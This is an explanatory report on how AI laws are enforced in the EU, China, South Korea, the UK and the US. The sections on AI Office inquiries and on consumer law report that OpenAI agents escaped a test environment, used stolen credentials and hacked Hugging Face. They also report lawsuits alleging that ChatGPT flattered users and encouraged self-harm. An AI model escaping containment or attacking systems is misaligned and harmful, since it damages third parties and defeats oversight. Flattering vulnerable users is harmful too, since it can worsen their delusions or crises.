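Crash reporting costs companies little, though they complain about the expense. NHTSA estimates about two hours per report and $2.4 million a year in labour for all the companies together, or roughly $22,000 each. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, questioned the agency's estimates, and some reports surely take longer than two hours. Even five times the estimated cost would be modest for a car manufacturer. Monitoring a hiring tool for discrimination could cost a small developer proportionately more, since somebody has to collect and compare the results from all its customers.

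Privacy is a stronger objection, especially for chatbots. A crash report can omit the driver's name and still be useful, but a report about a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager may make little sense without the conversation. Regulators could follow NHTSA's practice of collecting basic facts first and requesting more only when they investigate. The company would report the type of harm and keep the conversation, and the regulator would see the conversation only if it had a specific reason to.

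Companies also fear that a report will help people sue them. The crash order reduces this risk because it covers unverified allegations, so filing a report admits very little. American rules on medical devices go further, stating that a report is not necessarily an admission of fault. A law on AI incidents could adopt the same rule while leaving injured people free to use the underlying evidence. It could also require companies to publish miles or hours of use, so that a careful company would not look worse than a careless one just because it has more customers.

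## Who enforces the rules in the European Union, and how do China, South Korea and the United Kingdom differ?

A developer that reports a serious incident under the EU AI Act must usually send the report to a national authority. As of mid-June 2026, six of the 27 member states had not named any authority under the act, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu. The act became law in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages, and the July 2026 amendment postponed some of them.

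### How the act sorts AI systems

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for.

| Group | Everyday examples | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Emotion recognition at work or school; social scoring; apps that "undress" people in photos | Do not sell or use | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the "undressing" apps |
| High-risk | CV sorting, credit scoring, exam marking, benefit decisions; AI in medical devices | Control risks, document, oversee | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
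| Subject to transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| Other | Spam filters, most video games | Almost none | – |

The same technology can fall into several groups. An employer may not use a camera to read its cashiers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use one to read its customers' emotions, but it must put up a notice. 高 (2026) uses this example in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* to explain the transparency duties. From December 2027, the shop's system will also be high-risk.

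Developers of chatbots must make sure users know they are talking to AI. They must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video. Companies that publish deepfakes must label them visibly. Developers had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks to systems on sale before August 2026, so all these duties now apply.

A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

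A developer can keep a tool out of the AI Act's high-risk group by showing that it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a common format. This exemption never covers tools that profile people, so software that scores applicants doesn't qualify. The act applies only to software that meets its definition of AI. Its preamble excludes systems that simply carry out rules written by people, so the act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging formula.

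### What developers and deployers must do

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the software company that sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain must identify the tool's risks, examine its training data for bias, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The company also needs a quality management system and technical documents that an inspector can follow. It must then declare that the tool complies, attach the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and enter the tool in an EU database.

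The supermarket has fewer duties than the developer. It must follow the developer's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the tool, and watch for problems. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and an applicant whom the decision seriously affects can ask what part the system played. Public bodies, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's rights before they first use a high-risk system.

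The act doesn't say how large a gap between men's and women's pass rates is acceptable, so a European developer must act on bias but can choose the measure it uses to decide whether there is any. New York City's hiring law has the opposite weakness, because it specifies a ratio but requires no action when the ratio is bad.

The 2026 amendment removes one obstacle to testing for bias. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, which an auditor needs to compare ethnic groups. The original act let only developers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose. The amendment also lets deployers and developers of other systems use it, if the use is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards, but it doesn't require them to test for bias.

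Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The rules require an outside certifier mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need one, such as many medical devices. Lawmakers thought that certifiers had too little experience with the other systems, such as hiring tools. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can extend outside checks to hiring or credit systems, but it must consider whether there are enough qualified certifiers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* page.

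Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker, and a false declaration gives an authority clear grounds for a penalty. But as with Canada's questionnaire, the people who want to launch the system judge whether it is ready. Any mistake they make will reach the public unless an authority happens to inspect the system.

### The July 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July and moved them to the dates in the table.

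Its preamble gives two reasons: delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A developer that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without a standard, a small company has to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is for a hiring tool, and may have to redo expensive work when the standard appears.

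However, several of the postponed duties need no technical standard, such as telling applicants that software is scoring them or keeping a log. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some obligations, including transparency. Keeping that date would have been the better compromise. The amendment instead gives deployers 16 more months before they have to tell applicants anything under the act. It also rewards governments for failing to appoint authorities on time, since that failure became a reason to postpone the duties.

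The delay also gives developers more time to release systems that qualify for the exemption for older designs. If a developer lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to private employers after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements. Many developers change their software so often that this exemption may not last long. But it gives developers a reason not to fix a flawed design, because the change could trigger the full set of duties.

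Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime. The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, but now they only need to take measures to help them learn.

Lawmakers did add one ban after users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, around New Year 2026. Since 2 December 2026, the act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A developer breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people report.

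That second test means the developer of a general image generator can't avoid responsibility by saying it never intended the images. The test is also more realistic than requiring developers to prevent every forbidden image. The act doesn't bind someone who uses such a system privately, though criminal law may.

### Which authority is responsible

National market surveillance authorities can order changes or withdrawals, or impose fines. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The amendment also put the office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines.

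| System | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, or a recommendation system inside Instagram | AI Office |
| A shop's chatbot that a small firm built on OpenAI's model | National market surveillance authority |
| A bank's own credit-scoring system | Usually the national financial supervisor |
| Software that helps police assess evidence | Usually the national data protection authority |
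| A tool that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Under this division, two regulators can be involved in a single case. If a supermarket in Lyon used a hiring tool that OpenAI had built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and a French authority would supervise the supermarket. A French authority that suspected OpenAI of a breach could ask the AI Office to act, and the office would have four months to say whether it would act.

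Data protection authorities can act whenever a system uses personal data, no matter who supervises it under the AI Act. Equality bodies, which handle discrimination, can obtain a system's documents through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. This could help a rejected job applicant whose only evidence is her own result. For hiring tools, though, equality bodies would have little to request now, because developers don't yet have to write those documents.

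The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain its system. If the company has broken the rules, the office can make it pay for the investigation. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

The act sets these maximum fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
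|---|---|
| Selling or using a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities false information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. The amendment extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger firms, except in cases involving banned systems. For a developer with 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaking a high-risk duty fell from €15 million to €3 million. Each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, so a benefit office that broke the rules might pay nothing.

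Anyone who believes a company has broken the act can complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not the breach affected them. The authority must take the complaint into account, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page, but the act doesn't require it to issue a decision. Data protection law is stronger on this point, because a complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court.

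Complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises go to the European Commission in Brussels. The Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires a name, contact details, the country and a detailed description of the breach. Employees and others who work with a developer can use a separate anonymous channel. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, companies that build on another firm's model have a third route, but they must identify themselves, and the firm they accuse may see the file. A small developer may hesitate to accuse the only supplier of the model it depends on.

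### Who is ready to enforce

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27. In June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine countries had named both of the required types of authority, 12 had made partial progress and six had named none.

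A more favourable count from September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), identified 72 responsible bodies in 30 countries (the EU's members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and classed only about two countries, including Bulgaria, as undefined. Some governments had acted over the summer, but the count also uses a different method, which includes authorities that governments have named and the Commission has not yet listed. A simple count can mislead. Denmark named authorities for the banned practices in 2025, yet *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026) reported in August that Danes still had no national supervisor or complaint route for the rules that had just taken effect.

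Two thirds of the countries in the September count divide enforcement among existing regulators. Ireland had named about 15 authorities by September 2025, according to Euronews (2025). A financial regulator already understands lending, but a member of the public may struggle to find the right authority among 15. Spain has created a dedicated agency, while the Netherlands relies mainly on its data protection authority.

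These counts show which bodies have legal authority, but not whether they have the staff or money to use it. Even the AI Office is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's model evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The amendment requires that the office receive adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to appoint an authority, which would put pressure on the government but wouldn't itself provide inspectors.

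By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have announced a fine under the act. The AI Office's best-known inquiries concern powerful models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In one incident in July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This exposed a gap in the act, which generally exempts testing before release. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

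The absence of fines for hiring or credit tools is a poor basis for judging regulators, because the main duties for such tools don't apply yet. The bans are a better test, because eight of them have applied since February 2025 and authorities have had the power to punish breaches since August 2025.

### What data protection authorities did first

Privacy regulators began acting against chatbots well before the AI Act applied. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and a question about the user's age.

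The fine was much less successful than the temporary order, which had led to changes for users within a month. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, finding that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, had failed to report a data leak, and had no proper age check. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, so three years of proceedings ended without a fine.

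The Garante also blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023 because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined the developer, Luka, €5 million and found that Replika's age checks were still inadequate. When the Chinese company DeepSeek replied in January 2025 that European law did not apply to it, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Italy's consumer authority closed a separate case against DeepSeek in early 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent facts.

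Ireland has an outsized role because its authority normally handles cross-border cases involving companies with their main EU office there, and many American technology companies have theirs in Dublin. In August 2024 the authority went to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and the social network X agreed to stop using the disputed data. In February 2026 the authority opened an inquiry into Grok's sexualised images.

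Data protection law suits questions about training data, consent and age checks better than questions about what a chatbot says to a suicidal user. The EU's Digital Services Act may do more to address what chatbots say. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under that law, so OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, considers the act the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use. On 11 November 2026 the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would cover addictive design, according to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. The proposal is not yet law. California's legislature dropped a similar idea from its chatbot law.

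### China: permission before launch

China checks many public chatbots before people can use them. Since August 2023, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. Under a 2024 technical standard, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second limit discourages excessive caution, which a crisis protocol like California's does not. The test could protect children, but it also enforces political censorship, because the forbidden material includes challenges to state power and the socialist system.

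Since September 2025, companies in China have had to put visible labels on much AI-made content and hidden labels in its files, and online platforms must check for the hidden labels. Rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities and relationships followed on 15 July 2026. The regulator's December 2025 draft of those rules called for a reminder to users of any age after two hours of continuous use, and for a person to take over the conversation if a user clearly spoke of suicide. Both proposals go further than California's requirements.

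Chinese authorities enforce these rules on a large scale. The regulator reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, though that figure doesn't measure how many of them had harmed anyone. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of a companion app, Alien Chat, to prison over the app's sexual conversations, and they appealed.

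### South Korea: broad duties, small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and resembles the EU's law more closely. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, lending, health care and public services. Companies must manage risks, arrange human supervision and, as far as technically possible, explain results. They must also tell users in advance when a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI, and label generated content.

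South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000. The EU's limit for similar breaches is several hundred times higher. The South Korean government also promised at least a year without fines, so companies are unlikely to face one before late January 2027. Until then, officials mainly offer advice. A large company could treat a fine this small as a business expense, although an order to correct a product might cost it far more.

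In South Korea, as in Italy, the privacy regulator acted first. In 2021 it fined the start-up Scatter Lab 103 million won for using people's private messages to build Iruda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old woman. In February 2025 it had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app. Downloads resumed in April after the company changed its privacy practices.

### The United Kingdom: existing regulators

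The United Kingdom has no general AI law. In 2023 the government published five principles, including fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) handles personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority handles banks, and Ofcom handles online safety.

This approach let the ICO inspect hiring tools three years before the EU's high-risk duties will apply. In November 2024 it published the results of its audits of companies that develop or supply them. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others inferred people's sex or ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted fully or in part. The audits were voluntary, so companies with the worst tools may have declined them. Even so, the ICO saw far more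 than New York's regulator could learn from published ratios.

In November 2025 Ofcom fined the company behind a "nudification" website £50,000 for lacking proper age checks, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok's images.

The weakness of the British model is that regulators can't act on harms outside their legal powers. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, but a companion app that only talks privately with one person can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap, which would require new legislation.

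## Who enforces the rules in the United States?

Like the United Kingdom, the United States has no general AI law. Congress has passed a few narrow measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. But as of December 2026, no federal statute sets general duties for hiring tools, credit scores or chatbots. Officials therefore rely mainly on laws that predate AI, especially consumer protection law.

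The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, enforces a state version. The state laws are often stronger. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has also broken a more specific rule, while many attorneys general can seek a penalty for every violation, including the first.

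### What makes a practice deceptive or unfair

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. For example, an advertisement might claim that doctors have tested a chatbot and found it safe for teenagers, when no doctor has. A reasonable parent would believe the claim and might let a 14-year-old use the chatbot because of it. The advertisement is deceptive even if the company meant no harm and no child has been harmed. The FTC would have a weaker case if the advertisement had only called the product "the world's friendliest chatbot", because reasonable people discount boasts.

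The FTC used this test against DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot it called a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled without admitting wrongdoing. A 2025 order required it to pay $193,000 and to have evidence for such claims in future.

A practice is unfair under federal law if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Suppose a company's own software detects that a 15-year-old is suicidal, but the chatbot goes on discussing methods with him. The possible injury is death, and neither a child in crisis nor a parent who can't see the conversation can reasonably avoid it. The company might reply that frank conversation helps many other users. That would be a good reason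 to let the chatbot discuss suicide, but a weak defence of continuing to discuss methods after the software has detected the risk.

Unfairness can also cover systems that score or identify people. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, more often in neighbourhoods where most residents were Black or Asian. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to stop using the technology for five years. Consumer law is harder to apply to job applicants, who usually haven't bought anything or been promised anything by the hiring tool's developer, so they have to rely mainly on discrimination law.

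### Pennsylvania and Florida

States have used these older laws most visibly against chatbot companies. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, calls Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI a landmark. The state alleges that characters on the platform presented themselves as licensed medical professionals. According to the analysis, states generally don't object when a doctor uses AI as an assistant, but do object when a company markets AI as a replacement for a doctor.

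Licensing law makes a case like this simpler to prove, because the state can show what the character wrote and that it had no licence without proving that anyone became ill. Character.AI has answered similar complaints by saying that its characters are fictional and its chats carry disclaimers. A disclaimer may persuade a court that users knew they were talking to software, but it is hard to reconcile with a character's claim to hold a licence. The company's bankruptcy doesn't automatically stop such a case, because federal bankruptcy law exempts actions that protect the public. The state may still have to wait with other creditors to collect any fine.

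Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Its attorney general accuses the company of facilitating a deadly mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the attack. The attorney general also wants a new law that would make companies whose chatbots take part in crimes pay heavy fines, compensate victims and submit to outside monitoring. He may want this law because a chat log can't show what the gunman would have done without ChatGPT.

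### Eight lawsuits in one day

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Arizona's is a Democrat.

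The eight states sued OpenAI separately instead of filing one joint case. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said separate suits let each state use its own consumer law, and Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Separate cases also give the states eight chances to win, but the courts may disagree with one another, and OpenAI has to defend the same product eight times.

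Zweifel-Keegan treats Arizona's five claims as a good guide to the rest. The table's last column is an inference from the legal tests, not part of Arizona's complaint.

| What Arizona alleges | Legal theory | Evidence that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings | Deception | What OpenAI said, and what its own tests showed at the time |
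| Hiding features that build dependence, such as flattery and a human-like manner | Deception by omission | What OpenAI knew, and whether users would have acted differently |
| Designing a dangerous, addictive product without adequate age checks or testing | Unfairness | Injuries, and the cost of a safer design |
| Offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice | Unfairness | How often the advice is wrong, and how much it helps people who can't afford a professional |
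| Failing to secure test environments, and hiding the hacking that resulted | Deception | What OpenAI told customers about security |

The claim about false statements is probably the easiest to prove, because Arizona only has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew. The claim about professional advice looks weaker under an unfairness test. Many people would otherwise get no advice, so the state would have to show that bad advice causes more harm than good advice prevents.

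Other states added their own claims. Arkansas alleges negligence, public nuisance, defective design and breaches of its privacy law for children and teenagers. Montana accuses OpenAI of collecting minors' data and precise locations without consent, and of using "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Iowa emphasises harm to older residents because it can increase the penalty.

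The states want civil penalties, damages, the deletion of data and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That request is unusual in a consumer case, and its connection to a teenager's conversations is remote. Courts have no agreed test for whether a model shares human values, whereas a judge can easily check whether a company has obeyed an order to stop making a false claim.

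OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The company also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

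Those figures describe typical teenagers, not the unusual ones in the lawsuits. If 990 teenagers use ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and ten use it for five hours, the average is still under 13 minutes. The same teenager can also use it for homework in the afternoon and for company at night.

OpenAI has a better argument when it asks for rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". A judgment against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, and teenagers could switch to another chatbot. Large cases can still influence other companies. In August 2026, Levy reports, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media and quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the OpenAI cases begin with much less support than the 2023 litigation against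 Meta, which involved 42 attorneys general.

### Consumer law and the escaped agents

The FTC acted on the same day as the eight states, sending OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for evidence, of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that they ask for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the agency plans to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands do not accuse either company of wrongdoing, and the FTC may close the investigation, negotiate a settlement or sue.

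The marketing documents matter because a security failure isn't automatically a deceptive practice. If a company told customers that it tested its models in isolation, the FTC could compare that claim with the engineers' knowledge that the models kept getting out.

California has already taken that step. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued two OpenAI entities over the July break-in at Hugging Face by the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction). He alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, an interference with rights that the whole community shares. Some of the facts are not in dispute:

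| Question | What OpenAI has acknowledged or replied | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in July? | Its agents escaped, used stolen credentials and exploited an unknown software flaw | About 700 agents attacked for roughly two and a half days |
| How often has OpenAI lost control of agents in testing? | It had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, according to the complaint | OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 |
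| Did OpenAI cooperate with the investigation? | It says it has engaged constructively | It answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages |
| Were its safety promises honest? | It says it takes the problem seriously, has published detailed reports and has strengthened its safeguards | It misled the public while knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards |

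California's most striking allegation is the difference between 27 and 80, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports. This difference would be strong evidence of deception if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list, but much weaker evidence if the company had described them as examples or counted only the serious cases. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation, as Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) describes, and that allegation is equally untested.

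OpenAI objects that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A shared problem doesn't excuse a false statement about it, but it is a stronger reason to regulate all the laboratories than to sue only one.

California is seeking court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against both entities, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californians against both, the total would be $5 billion. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals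 court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

These cases show how broadly consumer law can apply, but a company learns what counts as an "unfair" test environment only after a judge has ruled, perhaps years later. A statute could set the standard in advance.

### Who has the staff to enforce the law?

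The New York attorney general's office has a new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, led by Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* reports that the unit will enforce the state's chatbot laws and, from January 2027, a law on the largest AI developers. It will also deal with AI-made intimate images, data security and advertisements that replace human performers with AI without disclosing it. The unit will develop policy proposals and help other investigators in the office with technical questions.

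A specialist unit helps because enforcers have to understand a company's test results before they can decide whether its advertising was false. But the same team will have to examine both frontier laboratories and fake celebrity endorsements. Colorado budgeted for less than one employee in the first year of its law on automated decisions.

States can compensate by working together. The eight suits against OpenAI draw on shared evidence, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts, and Iowa led 15 states in an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident in August. In the tobacco and opioid cases, many states also hired private law firms that took a share of the proceeds. This lets a small office fight a large company, but it favours cases with large payouts. Such a firm is unlikely to take a case against a tenant-screening software developer with $3 million in annual revenue, even if the software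 wrongly rejects thousands of people.

Politics may also affect which cases states pursue. Most state attorneys general are elected, and voters can more easily understand the harm done by a chatbot that encourages a child to hurt himself than the harm done by a small statistical bias in a hiring tool.

### What federal specialist agencies still do

Federal discrimination law applies to a decision whether a person or a program makes it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles complaints of job discrimination. In 2023 it obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company that it had accused of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing.

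That case concerned an explicit age rule, which is rare. Hiring tools more often cause disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group without any proof of intent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest possible priority. The order did not change the main employment statute, so applicants can still sue over disparate impact, but they have largely lost the help of the federal agency that can demand an employer's records.

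Credit regulation has followed a similar course. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if they use a complicated model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the banking regulators share responsibility for enforcing this rule. But the administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff in 2025, and that November the bureau set out to remove disparate impact from its credit rules.

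States can fill some of this gap too. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which it had accused of failing to test its AI lending model for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and immigrant applicants. Earnest denied the allegations. The state relied partly on its consumer protection law, since a loan applicant, unlike a job applicant, is plainly a consumer.

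In health care, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device, including much of the software that looks for tumours in scans. General chatbots usually fall outside this system, even when they answer medical questions. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule has required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by tools that support decisions about patients. Neither the FDA's reviews nor this rule covers a teenager who asks ChatGPT about mixing drugs, which is one reason states have turned to consumer law.

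### The fight over state laws

The states' growing role has led to a long argument over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that vote suggests, because a compromise had collapsed the night before and even the provision's leading supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Republicans were trying again that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), but Congress left the idea out of its annual defence bill.

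President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. It called on Congress to pass a national law that would leave state laws on child safety and some other subjects in place.

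An executive order can't void a state law by itself. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but an executive order is mainly an instruction to the president's officials. Suppose New York's attorney general sues a company for operating a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol, and the company answers that the president opposes state AI laws. The judge will ask which federal statute, valid regulation or part of the Constitution conflicts with New York's law. If the company can't name one, the case continues.

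The task force therefore has to persuade judges. It can argue that a state law restricts free speech or burdens trade between states too heavily. The second argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raise most of those pigs outside California. The threat to withhold money is also limited, because Congress controls federal spending and the president can't freely add his own conditions.

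EPIC, the advocacy group that criticised Colorado's new law, has opposed every federal move to preempt state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Its claim that no president or agency can erase these laws is right about the president but slightly too broad about agencies. A federal agency's regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency power over the subject, but Congress has given no agency general power over AI.

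Federal pressure can still influence state law where an order has no legal force. The Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law, and the state repealed most of the law's duties before the court decided the case. Colorado's legislators already had doubts about the law and had postponed it once, so the federal action was probably not the only cause.

Congress has considered several bills since then. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, the leading laboratories would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft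 within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Much would depend on the meaning of "development". A law requiring employers to tell applicants about a hiring tool would probably survive because it concerns the tool's use, but a law requiring the developer to test the tool for bias before selling it might not. A crisis protocol could count as regulating either use or development, because a company can add a filter to a finished chatbot or train the model to respond differently. The eight states' demand for limits on self-improving models is even closer to regulating development, and OpenAI could argue that such a statute barred the demand.

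In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would protect people more than simply freezing state AI laws would. But a duty aimed at dangerous models might not help a woman rejected by a résumé filter, and her state could lose the power to help her.

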